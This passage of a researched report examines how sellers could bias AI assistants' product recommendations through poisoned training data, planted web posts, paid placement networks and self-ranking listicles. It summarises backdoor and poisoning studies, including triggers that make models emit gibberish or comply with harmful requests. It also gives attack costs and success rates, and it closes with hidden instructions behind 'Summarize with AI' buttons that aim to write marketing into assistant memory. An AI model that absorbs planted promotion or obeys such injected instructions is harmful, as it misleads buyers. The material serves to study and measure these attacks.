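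A seller would need to post roughly 6,300 comments to plant 250 documents, since about 4% of attempts on pages with comments get through. This assumes that the crawler visits those pages. The 0.13% success rate across all pages implies about 190,000 attempts, but most of those would be on pages with no comments, which a seller would skip.

### What the 250 documents did

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

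Researchers pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each planted document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase, and then random tokens, the word fragments that models process. The aim was to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

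In further experiments, the team made models switch from English to German after a trigger, or comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. None of the experiments involved a product preference, which is probably harder to plant. The trigger phrase appears almost nowhere in the clean data, so nothing there contradicts what the model learns about it, whereas the web is full of other opinions about any well-known brand. The seller also needs the preference to show up in answers to ordinary questions, since customers will not type a secret phrase.

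Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish would survive the later stages of training. Further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German.

### Preferring one brand to its rival

Graf and colleagues planted commercial preferences for Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They mixed short questions and answers that favoured the first company in each pair into the pretraining text of five small models, then gave the models ordinary instruction tuning. They tested each model on pairs of sentences that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the sentence with the planted preference. Models trained on clean text scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added.

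| Parameters | 0.001% planted, before tuning | 0.001% planted, after tuning | 0.1% planted, before tuning | 0.1% planted, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the training data here too. The smallest model was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, 0.01% of its data, and its score rose by 9.5 points before tuning. A model with 709 million parameters was trained on about 284,000 planted tokens, 0.001% of its data, and its score rose by 11.1 points, although its data contained eleven times as much other text.

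But the attack needs a lot of planted text. At the lowest share, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. Those documents were long, but a planted comment has only about 50 tokens, so a seller would need about 10,000 surviving comments and would have to post some 260,000 to get them. After tuning, the gain was only 2.3 points.

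Among the five small models tested, the larger ones kept less of the effect after tuning. Commercial models are far larger and might keep almost none of it, but a trend across five small models is weak evidence for that.

Preference training can also change which brands a model recommends. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) prompted 102 models to name a brand and then to recommend one in each of 42 categories. In 26 categories, the brand recommended most often differed from the one named most often. For running shoes, the models most often named Nike but recommended Brooks. Parikh then examined three open models at each stage of training. Preference training raised the probability of choosing the eventual top recommendation over the most commonly named brand by 11 to 24 percentage points.

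The training data contained almost no brand comparisons. Among 260,000 pairs of answers used to train one model, Parikh found only three in which the preferred answer to a request for advice named the eventual favourite first. Training unrelated to a seller's product may therefore strengthen or erase a preference the seller has planted, and the seller can't predict which. Pretraining still matters because it supplies the candidate brands. Before any tuning, one model usually completed a sentence recommending a browser with Firefox, and a sentence about a well-known browser with Chrome.

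### Advertisements in fine-tuning data

Poisoning a model during fine-tuning takes far fewer examples, but the seller has to get them into a much smaller and more closely controlled dataset. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) introduced AutoPoison, a method in which an AI model answers ordinary questions with a brand worked into each answer, and the attacker adds these answers to the training data. Shu and colleagues put answers mentioning McDonald's in 1% to 10% of a set of 52,000 examples. The tuned models then mentioned McDonald's in answers to new questions, and larger models in the same family did so more often. Llama 2, the newest model tested, was more resistant when the share was 5% or less. A fictional brand worked better than McDonald's.

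Shu and colleagues counted mentions of McDonald's, which are not always good advertising. When asked for an unpopular opinion, one model answered that McDonald's is a terrible fast-food chain. Another answer listed McDonald's among Sweden's most famous companies. They also report that the poisoning did not lower the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. But the model they tested scored about 25% with or without poisoning, which is what guessing would achieve on four-choice questions, so this is weak evidence about whether a developer would notice damage to a capable model.

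In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) measured how an advertisement spreads from one model to another. Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The researchers put 25 product-review summaries that promoted an invented shop, Gibble, among 10,000 training examples for the teacher. The teacher then promoted Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries and never in other tasks. The student promoted it in 76.9% of its review summaries, a difference within the variation between runs.

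In a second version, the researchers spread 50 planted examples over many tasks. On tasks neither model had been trained on, the teacher promoted Gibble 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%, so here the student clearly amplified the advertising.

These results rely on conditions that favour the attacker. Chaudhari and colleagues assumed that the attacker bribes some of the contractors who write training examples. They also kept the teacher's ordinary tasks separate from the student's, so the planted examples were apparently the only review summaries of this kind in the teacher's tuning data. A developer whose tuning data included thousands of honest summaries might see a much smaller effect.

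The planted examples don't have to be about the product's market. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a model trained on altered organic chemistry examples advertised NordVPN, a real internet privacy service. A filter that only checks examples about internet services would miss the altered chemistry examples.

Poisoned training data can also make image models insert logos into their output. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) blended logos into the pictures of a fine-tuning dataset and left the captions unchanged. The logo then appeared, without anyone requesting it, in 10–14% of the tuned model's images when a quarter of the training pictures contained it, and in 40–45% when all of them did. People rarely noticed the alterations in single pictures, but an AI model shown several at once could spot the repeated logo.

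A brand is easier to attach to a single kind of object. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only on backpacks, altering 5% of the pictures was enough to get it into almost half of the test images. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) added 500 pictures of Pepsi, labelled "cola", to a fine-tuning set of 100,000. After three passes through the data, most requests for cola produced something like the Pepsi logo. In all these experiments, planted data seems to work best where there is little competing data, which again favours obscure products over famous ones.

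### Would a seller choose training or retrieval?

Suppose that being recommended in every relevant answer would be worth $5,000 a month to the maker of a blood-pressure monitor. If a 2.3-point shift in a model's preference led to recommendations in another 2.3% of those answers, the maker would earn $115 a month, or $1,380 a year. Even at one cent each, the 260,000 comments would cost $2,600, more than the maker would earn from them in a year. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated attack on supplement questions, one altered post reached 10% of reports, which would be worth $500 a month here. For a carmaker with $5 million a month at stake, the 2.3% gain would be worth $115,000 a month. These are rough comparisons between very different tests, but they suggest that only sellers with large markets could profit from pretraining attacks.

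The seller also has to wait for poisoned training data to take effect. A new page can affect AI search as soon as a search engine indexes it, but training data has to be collected and filtered before a developer can train and release a model. COYO-700M alone took nearly a year to collect. By the time the model comes out, the seller may have replaced the product.

Targeting retrieval also gives the seller faster feedback than poisoning training data. The seller can ask an AI search service a question, see whether it cites the planted page, and revise the page the same day. With training data, even if a newly released model favors the seller's monitor, the planted comments may not be the reason. This uncertainty also protects a dishonest seller, because investigators can't easily trace a learned preference back to whoever planted it.

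Poisoning training data has two advantages over manipulating search results. The effect can last longer, because moderators can delete a comment from a website but not from a model that has already learned from it, and developers may reuse the old data for the next model. A learned preference can also affect answers the assistant gives without searching. Parikh put the two-step brand question to Claude Opus 5.5 in all 42 categories with web search available, and it never searched. The questions were very short, though, and detailed shopping requests may be more likely to prompt a search.

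An article that a seller writes for AI search may later end up in training data at no extra cost. This loop, which Lian Yunbo warned about, seems a more likely route for commercial bias than a campaign aimed at training alone.

### The missing commercial cases

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a company changing a commercial language model's recommendations by planting training data. In recommender systems, however, fake ratings and clicks are themselves training data. They are enough of a problem for platforms that Li and colleagues (2021) wrote a paper on detecting fake clicks in online shopping at large scale.

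Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks on two image datasets by searching for web addresses that had changed owners and now returned different pictures. In one dataset they found a single match, an expired address bought by a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. In the other, they checked only a sample of the altered sites and found none. This search would not have found planted comments or articles, or anything added before the datasets were assembled.

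Detecting such a case in a commercial model would be much harder. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, planted praise looks like ordinary marketing, and there is no otherwise identical model without it for comparison. A developer that found tampering might prefer to fix it quietly. If someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that such cases exist, and existing searches would have found them only 5% of the time, finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 49%. The cost and delay of poisoning training data are better reasons to think it is rare.

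## Tests on live AI search services

Tampering with retrieval shows results quickly, so researchers and journalists can test it on live AI search services. Several did so in 2026, and nearly all of them wrote about things they had invented so that they could trace any mention in an answer to their own pages.

### Which sites the services cite, and who can post on them

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines ten services: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI search and six Chinese assistants. In March 2026, a team at Fudan University asked them 120 questions about products, technical facts, news and opinions. The answers contained 17,211 citations of 6,356 sites. Grok produced more than a third of the citations, so the figures for each service are more useful than the totals.

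Some services rely heavily on a few sites. The 20 most-cited sites received 71% of the citations from Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, but only 21% of those from DeepSeek. Wenxin gave 24% of its citations to sites that Baidu owns, about 14 times the share that the other services gave them. ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, favoured its owner's sites almost as strongly.

On average, eight of a service's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. The team tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Fifteen platforms had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting, and 18 of the 22 reviewed posts within minutes or with no visible delay. Reddit, one of the most-cited sites, was harder to use because new accounts must first build up a record and moderators delete many posts. An open site may still get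 most of its citations from posts by established authors, so the team also tested whether services would cite posts by newcomers.

### A concept, an opinion and a product

Liu and colleagues published 27 articles in April 2026, one per topic on each of nine platforms. The three topics were an invented engineering protocol for fuel tanks in space, the opinion that AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and an invented ergonomic keyboard. Each article contained distinctive names and figures that the team could look for in answers. The team then queried all ten services daily for a week.

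| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers citing one, from the first citation onward | Answers repeating a planted detail, from the first citation onward | Answers citing one, whole week (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | 39% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | 9% |

The middle columns cover only services that cited a planted article, starting from the day each first did so. The last column covers all services and days, assuming that the week's 1,004 answers were split evenly among the topics. Articles about the invented concept did far better than those on the other two topics, even though they all followed the same template. Many people had already written about AI and programming jobs, which probably made the planted opinion harder to notice. But the questions also asked for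 different things on each topic, so Liu and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to competition from existing writing.

The choice of site strongly affected whether the services cited an article. For five little-known travel destinations, the team put one article on a site that the services often cited and a matching article, with conflicting details, on a site that they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first every time. On the rarely or never cited sites, the team had to post at least 20 articles before a service picked one up. In the worst case, 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site went uncited for a week.

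Publishing more articles on the same site brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. The team invented six devices and published between one and 20 articles about each on the Chinese portal Sohu. The device with one article received 24 citations, and the device with 20 received 128, or 5.3 times as many. This is close to the square-root version of Tullock's contest, which halves the firms' spending. The comparison is loose, because no rival was publishing and each number of articles was tested on a different device. An answer can also cite several articles, so the number of answers affected probably rose by less than the number of citations.

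Deleting a page didn't immediately stop services from citing it. The team removed all 27 articles after the measurements on day 11, but Doubao still cited the invented concept on each of the remaining four days of the test.

### Ten more invented subjects

To check that the first result was not a fluke, the team repeated the test with ten other invented subjects. It published one post about each on the three platforms that had worked best before, then asked all ten services three questions a day about each subject for a week. This produced 210 answers per subject and 2,100 in all.

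| Invented subject | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating a planted detail | Services that cited a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography project | 58.1% | 56.2% | 8 |
| Snack shop | 51.0% | 47.6% | 7 |
| Bookshop | 36.2% | 31.9% | 5 |
| Abstract concept | 36.2% | 34.8% | 6 |
| Soymilk shop | 35.2% | 30.5% | 5 |
| Theme park | 32.4% | 28.1% | 5 |
| Television show | 29.5% | 24.3% | 6 |
| Toy | 22.9% | 17.6% | 4 |
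| Smart doorway latch | 22.4% | 16.7% | 3 |
| Scented storage box | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Overall, 32.4% of the answers cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated a planted detail. The first experiment's result of eight services out of ten was at the top of the range. Only one of the ten new subjects matched it, and a typical subject reached five or six services.

The three physical products had the three lowest citation rates. Overall, the services cited them in 15% of answers, compared with 40% for the other seven subjects. Competition from real products could explain this, since shops already sell many toys, latches and storage boxes. But three products are a small sample, and Liu and colleagues think the storage box failed because the services took its name to mean something else.

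The replication also found that answers citing a planted post usually repeated a detail from it. For the latch, 47 answers cited a post and 35 repeated a detail, and the toy's figures were similar. In the earlier keyboard test, 31 answers cited a planted article but only four repeated a planted detail, which had suggested that services might cite product pages without adopting their claims.

DeepSeek cited none of the ten new subjects or the original three topics. This fits Zhang Dezhi's description of how DeepSeek grades its sources, with self-publishing accounts near the bottom. Or DeepSeek's search index may be slower to pick up new posts. Either way, a seller who succeeds on Doubao can't assume the same posts will work elsewhere.

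### One purchase for $14

The team also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique, to test whether a small payment could buy this kind of visibility. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms, through accounts that had previously posted about unrelated trades. Eighty-eight minutes after the payment, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated planted terms that no service had produced before the purchase.

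This single case shows that the whole chain can work, and quickly, but not how often it works. Even a vendor who succeeds in only 5% of attempts could have succeeded the first time anybody checked. The purchase also concerned a technique that no other page mentioned.

### Data voids

A data void is a subject about which little or nothing exists online. Golebiewski and boyd first described how people exploit data voids in ordinary search engines by coining a term, filling the web with pages about it and encouraging others to look it up. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026), from New York University Abu Dhabi, tested the same tactic on AI search. The team published one page about each of 56 made-up claims. One page connected a hair tool said to cure headaches with CES, the electronics trade fair. After 25 days, the team asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's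 Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a citation. Where the page was hosted made the biggest difference:

- On an established site more than six years old, pages appeared in 56% of answers.
- On new sites that the team had submitted to Google by hand, they appeared in 29%.
- On new sites that the team left for search engines to find, they appeared in none of 135 answers.

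A company's own site can get into AI answers, but search engines have to find it first. Judging by these figures, the Fudan team's WordPress posts may have failed because search engines had not found them.

Pages with statistics, inline citations and an early summary did not do detectably better than pages without them. Only ten pages lacked these features, so the team could have missed a modest effect, but they could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds. On the live web, getting a page retrieved for the model seems to be harder than wording it well, which is what laboratory studies of GEO concentrate on.

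Guerra and colleagues count a planted page as successful even when the answer warns the reader about it. Of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, 40 contained such a warning. The other 109, or 22% of all answers, presented the made-up information without one. Among the 149, warnings appeared in 41% of answers to sceptical questions and 16% of answers to neutral ones. Planted pages appeared almost as often in answers to sceptical questions (28%) as in answers to neutral ones (31%).

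A data void is the easiest case to manipulate. If a name exists nowhere else, the planted page is the best match as soon as the search engine indexes it, while a new page about blood-pressure monitors has to displace reviews, shops and health sites. No other page contradicts the planted claims, and the language model learned nothing about the subject in training. The question also helps, because it contains the invented name. Guerra and colleagues tested questions such as whether a particular invented supplement is safe for a child, and excluded broad ones such as which supplements are safe for children. The Fudan replication seems to have used names too, since a misread name mattered there.

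This case suits researchers because they can trace each claim to its source and real buyers are unlikely to come across the false page. Guerra and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound, since a real campaign could publish many pages. That description is reasonable for data voids, but it doesn't carry over to subjects that already have plenty of coverage. The study leaves that comparison to future work.

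### A hot-dog champion and a nonexistent wristband

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked the best hot dog eaters among technology journalists and put himself first. He cited a contest in South Dakota that never happened. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, Germain said in Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Germain also invented a list of traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. Google's AI Overview repeated that list when the interviewer searched for it during the recording.

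Both subjects were data voids. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that hardly anybody had ever searched for hot-dog-eating journalists. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a rival article that put herself first, but the AI service still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC story and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC story said it was false. This is one anecdote, but it is more informative than the other tests because it is the only one in which a second person tried to take the first one's place.

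The Chinese wristband case comes from the state broadcaster CCTV's annual consumer-rights programme in March 2026. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* (roughly, "Have AI models been 'poisoned'?") reprints the text of the report. An industry insider had invented the wristband, the Apollo-9, and the GEO software's articles about it included made-up user feedback and ratings.

First, the software posted two articles. Two hours later, the insider asked one assistant what the Apollo-9 was like. The assistant described the wristband's "quantum entanglement sensing" and recommended it for older people, using one of the articles as its source. This was another data void, since the question named a product that existed only in those articles.

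The insider then published 11 articles over three days: eight "expert" reviews, two industry rankings and one user review. This time, the assistants were asked only to recommend smart health wristbands, a category with many real products. Two assistants recommended the Apollo-9 and placed it near the top.

The articles in the broadcast were ordinary advertising that anyone could read, although China Media Project (2026) describes this kind of manipulation as embedding hidden instructions. The software's operator told CCTV that GEO had created a boom for websites that sell space for such articles, some of which publish hundreds a day. Cheng reported in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (2026) that Chinese regulators and experts were warning about the practice within two days of the programme.

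### What this means for crowded product categories

The second wristband test is the best direct evidence that planted articles can get a product recommended in a crowded category, but it is limited. The report doesn't say how many assistants the insider asked or whether they gave the same answer again. Two out of ten would be much less alarming than two out of three. Recommendations change a lot between runs, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found with ChatGPT, so the wristband may have appeared only occasionally. A television programme also has an obvious reason to show the attempts that worked.

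The Fudan results give some reason to expect lower success where real rivals exist. The planted opinion, on a much-discussed subject, appeared in 5% of answers, and the invented products did worse than most other inventions. But none of the tests promoted a real product against established brands with thousands of genuine reviews. Liu and colleagues say that competitive commercial topics may require more posts, older accounts or more engagement from other users, which would raise the cost. They also excluded health products for safety, so their success rates can't be assumed to apply to a product like a blood-pressure monitor.

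Even a crowded product category contains data voids, because every new brand name starts as one. Suppose a seller advertises an unknown blood-pressure monitor on social media. A buyer who asks an assistant for the best monitor will probably hear about established brands. A more careful buyer who has seen the advertisement and asks whether that monitor is accurate may get an answer based entirely on the seller's own pages. The tests suggest that AI search is least reliable when a buyer is trying to check an unfamiliar product.

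## Measurements of paid manipulation in search and AI answers

Tests with invented products show that manipulation can work, but not how common it is. To measure that, researchers have to count real articles, accounts and links. They can rarely see who paid for these, so most studies count visible signs that tend to accompany payment.

### Product reviews in ordinary search

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, provide a baseline from before AI answers became common. Between August 2022 and September 2023, they repeatedly ran 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones", on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They looked for affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when a reader clicks or buys.

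Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages in Google's results, 41% in DuckDuckGo's and 42% in Bing's. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that most results had them. For the same queries, 18% of the results from a simple research search engine that ranks pages by their words had affiliate links, so Google's rate was about 1.6 times this baseline and Bing's 2.3 times. This is a fairer comparison than a large collection of popular web pages, where only 2.35% had affiliate links, because most web pages aren't reviews and somebody who searches for the best headphones wants reviews.

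Pages near the top of the results had more affiliate links on average, and their wording was more repetitive. The researchers also classified the most common sites by hand. Of the 45 in Google's results, four were spam and seven were "review farms", which mass-produce low-effort product lists. Of the 62 in Bing's results, 14 were spam. The two people who classified the sites disagreed on about a quarter of them, often over whether a site was a review farm or an ordinary magazine.

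Google's ranking updates pushed out many spam sites within two weeks, but pages full of affiliate links slowly returned between updates. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, so the answer to the title's question is roughly no, at least for spam. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the study "looked narrowly at product review content". It did, but these are the searches that sellers most want to influence. A more serious limitation is that an affiliate link only shows how a page earns money, and sites that test products properly earn commissions too.

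### How GEOHunter found a network of accounts

A paid placement is harder to recognise than an affiliate page because it can look like any other article. For *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. One article appeared on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and the other on the news platform 360kuai.

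A language model then read the titles of the accounts' other articles and picked out likely clients. The team searched for client names that were specific and rare in ordinary writing, which led to more accounts. An account joined the network if it had published since 2025 and had done at least one of the following:

- written about two or more clients
- used the same or nearly the same title as another account for the same client
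- published about a client within a day of at least two other accounts

The team found more client names to search for in the new accounts' articles. It stopped searching each platform when fewer than 15% of the accounts found over five searches were new members of the network.

This process found 3,755 accounts on Bilibili, 360kuai and Baijiahao, Baidu's self-publishing platform. The team collected articles from 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets. The remaining 1,985 accounts had published about 733,000 articles, and the team classed 466,357 of them as placements. Most of the others were reposted news and company announcements, which make an account look like a trade publication.

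These accounts have a median of 9 followers on Bilibili, compared with 913 for the genuine news outlets that appeared in the same searches. Their articles therefore depend on search engines and AI assistants to reach readers. On Baijiahao, however, the median account has thousands of followers.

Earlier studies of Chinese search spam mostly found gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies. In this network, 96% of the placements for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary goods and services. Consumer goods made up 36%, health products 17% and financial services 14%.

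Listicles grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025 on the core Bilibili accounts, not counting those that mainly publish carmakers' press releases. Most of the change came from accounts that first appeared in 2025, which published half of that year's placements, 79% of them listicles. Among accounts that were busy in both years, the median listicle share rose only from 7% to 10%. Chinese assistants were adding web search at the time, which would explain why vendors opened accounts for a new kind of article, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

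In one paid campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements naming the same bicycle brand between June 2024 and September 2026. Many called it the king in a supposed hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers. Vendors also reuse articles across sites. When a Bilibili placement reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title, the two came out within an hour of each other 49% of the time.

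The network changed its titles after the national broadcast about the invented wristband in March 2026, but it didn't shrink noticeably. Titles advertising a ranking fell from 50% of placements on the core Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. Tang and colleagues conclude that platforms should look for coordination between accounts, because a filter trained on one kind of article soon goes out of date.

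### How accurate are the labels?

The only articles the team knows were paid for are the two it ordered. It inferred that the rest were paid for, and it checked these inferences on fairly small samples.

To test the rule on accounts, one person read the full article lists of 72 Bilibili accounts and judged 65 to be part of the network. The rule accepted 60 of those 65 and five of the seven ordinary accounts, so its precision, the share of accepted accounts that were correct, was 92%. Accepting all 72 accounts would have given 90%, so the test provides almost no evidence of whether the rule can keep ordinary accounts out. An unpaid blogger who reviews two niche brands could meet the first condition. The rule could also mistake several vendors that share clients for one operation.

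For placements, only 11% of the 466,357 articles named an identified client in the title. The team labelled most of the others from wording typical of promotional titles, or with a classifier that had learned from a language model's judgments. One person checked 153 Bilibili articles and agreed with 89% of the labels. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for agreement that would happen by chance:

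$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Here $\kappa$ was 0.52, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement. The labels are therefore moderately reliable.

The overall scale remains large despite these doubts. If 11% of the labels on all 733,000 articles were wrong, and every mistake were an ordinary article counted as a placement, about 386,000 placements would remain. The search also missed some accounts. The team estimates that it found about 66% of the Bilibili accounts that can be found by searching for client names.

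### What share of AI citations came from the network

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine AI search services for recommendations in nine categories where the network had clients, such as liver pills and road bikes. Most services answered each question three times. The team could retrieve 1,580 of the pages the services cited and used three rules to decide which came from the network.

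| Rule | A cited page counts if | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | A network account published it | 4.5% |
| Extended | It meets the strict rule, its title closely matches a network article about the same client, or its byline names a network account | 7.2% |
| Broad | It meets the extended rule or names the client at all | 20% |

The strict rule misses copies on sites outside the three platforms. The broad rule includes genuine news coverage of the client, so 20% is an upper limit for pages about the client that the question targeted. The shares varied widely between services. Under the strict rule, 18% of the pages cited by Baidu's Wenxin came from the network, mostly through Baidu's own Baijiahao. ChatGPT cited none under the strict or extended rule. DeepSeek had the lowest share under the broad rule, 5%, and had also cited none of the Fudan team's planted posts.

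The team chose questions that the network's articles were written to answer, so these figures don't estimate how much of AI search in general comes from paid articles. Other questions would presumably turn up fewer of them. The ChatGPT and Gemini results came from developer interfaces running models from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of what those services' users see now. The team couldn't test ByteDance's Doubao, which blocks access from outside mainland China.

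### Why the naming rates don't show cause and effect

A second test covered 14 clients with long-running campaigns. The team asked eight services one question about each client's category, three times, and scored 334 answers. The answers named the client 52% of the time and a leading brand outside the network 68% of the time. With only 14 questions, a gap of this size could be due to chance. Results varied widely by category, with five clients appearing in at least 79% of the answers about their category and four appearing in 17% or fewer.

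Nobody knows how often the services would have named these brands without the placements, so the 52% can't be read as the network's success rate. Some clients also get genuine press coverage. Answers named the client 59% of the time when they cited a page that mentioned it, and 15% of the time when they cited no such page. That difference can't be read as the effect of the placements either, because a well-known brand will appear in more pages and more answers whether or not it pays for articles.

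How often a client was named was also unrelated to how many articles it had published. Among the 14 clients, the correlation was −0.26, well within the range of chance. A further test of 40 clients with varying numbers of placements found a correlation of almost exactly zero, though it used only one question per client on three services.

This might mean that extra articles achieve nothing. It could also happen if they help, because brands have more reason to buy placements the less AI assistants recommend them. Suppose one maker of blood-pressure monitors appears in 50% of answers without paying, while an obscure rival buys 500 articles and rises from 10% to 50%. Both would end up with the same naming rate, and publishing volume would look irrelevant.

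To measure the effect of placements, someone would have to choose at random which products get them, or at least record the answers before a campaign starts and compare them with those for similar products. The Fudan team's experiments come closer to this because they used invented products, which couldn't have appeared in any answer beforehand. But invented products aren't typical of real ones.

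Individual phrases are better evidence of influence than the averages. Wenxin repeated the "one king and four queens" hierarchy in two of three answers about road bikes. It cited a network article and another page that shared a 2,630-character passage with that article. The brand's reputation might explain why Wenxin named it, but not the unusual phrase. Google's AI Overviews gave an established rival the title of king and attributed the client's claim to commercial promotion. The services were also hard to influence when an official record contradicted the promotion. When asked whether a stock-advice firm in the network was reliable, they mentioned its regulatory penalties in 19 of 25 answers.

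### Companies that rank themselves first

Many companies publish listicles on their own sites, which doesn't require a network of accounts. In a June 2026 article excerpted in beSpacific's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized*, The Atlantic found that the project-management company ClickUp had published nearly 300 of them, and that the design platform Figma had published at least six that put its own products first. Figma told the magazine that the lists help people understand how it compares with other tools.

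*Self-Promotional Content Data Study*, by the marketing firms Minuttia and Convex Works, put 18,084 questions about software to Google Search and five AI services. Of the listicles these services cited, 34–47% were self-promotional. These lists ranked the vendor's own product first 87% of the time, and only 16% clearly disclosed who was behind them. The vendors' share ranged from 12% to 76% depending on the type of software. The citations were spread across many vendors, with the 20 most-cited receiving only 6% of them.

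This study also examines more recent ordinary Google results than Bevendorff and colleagues did. But it counts companies' own lists instead of affiliate links, and only for software, so the two studies can't show whether search has become better or worse.

*Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports on 10,000 cited web addresses. AI answers mentioned a vendor 39% of the time when they cited its own list, compared with 19% otherwise, and recommended it 7% of the time, compared with 4%. If every recommendation also counts as a mention, about one mention in five was a recommendation in both cases. The lists therefore seem to go with more mentions, but not with more favourable ones. It is also unclear whether the lists cause the extra mentions, because an AI service may be more likely to cite a vendor's page when the question already suits the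 vendor's product.

A company that publishes a list ranking its own product first can help the competitors it includes. Ray (2026), a search marketer, checked Google's AI Overviews for 100 business-product queries on three dates between April and June 2026. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray argues that for many brands such a list now helps their rivals. Makosiewicz (2026), in *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)*, reached a similar conclusion from four months of data at Ahrefs, which sells SEO software. An AI answer could cite a company's page and still recommend a competitor. A plausible reason is that a list of ten products gives the model nine others it could recommend, with descriptions of each.

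Some agencies avoid this problem by putting the praise on other companies' sites. According to a January 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by PPC Land (2026), the American agency First Page Sage places a flattering claim about a client on at least ten websites, most of which belong to its other clients. For example, several company blogs said that a hot tub was top-rated for people with sciatica. A count of vendors' own listicles would miss such claims. The method has limits. When one client wanted ChatGPT to stop saying that the company was based in China, First Page Sage's chief executive admitted that the agency could not compete with the major news outlets that had already reported this.

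### Promotion on Reddit

Reddit is an obvious target, and moderators of its supplement communities have already reported attempts like those in the Cornell Tech study. But the studies here don't measure how many Reddit comments are paid for. Counting them would be difficult because a single paid comment from an old account looks like a customer's opinion, and moderators delete some of the clumsier ones before researchers can collect them.

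The evidence is better on which comments an AI system uses. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, asked Reddit Answers, the site's AI search feature, 10,000 questions three times each. They compared the comments it used with 14.7 million comments from the same discussions and from others it had retrieved. Reddit Answers strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and that replied directly to the original post. It was also more likely to use comments written in formal, directive language than accounts of personal experience.

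A promoter therefore has good reason to pay for votes as well as comments. The preference for directive language may also help promoters, since "buy this one" is easier to write convincingly than a detailed story about owning the product. Goyal and colleagues studied advice on subjects such as money, health and relationships, so the same preferences may not apply to shopping. Repeated answers differed mostly because different posts were retrieved, so even a popular planted comment would appear only some of the time.

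### Instructions addressed to the AI system

Some companies give the AI system instructions instead of trying to persuade it. The clearest commercial case is the 50 or so texts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one of the companies sold security services. Some were written to save whole paragraphs of marketing copy in the assistant's memory.

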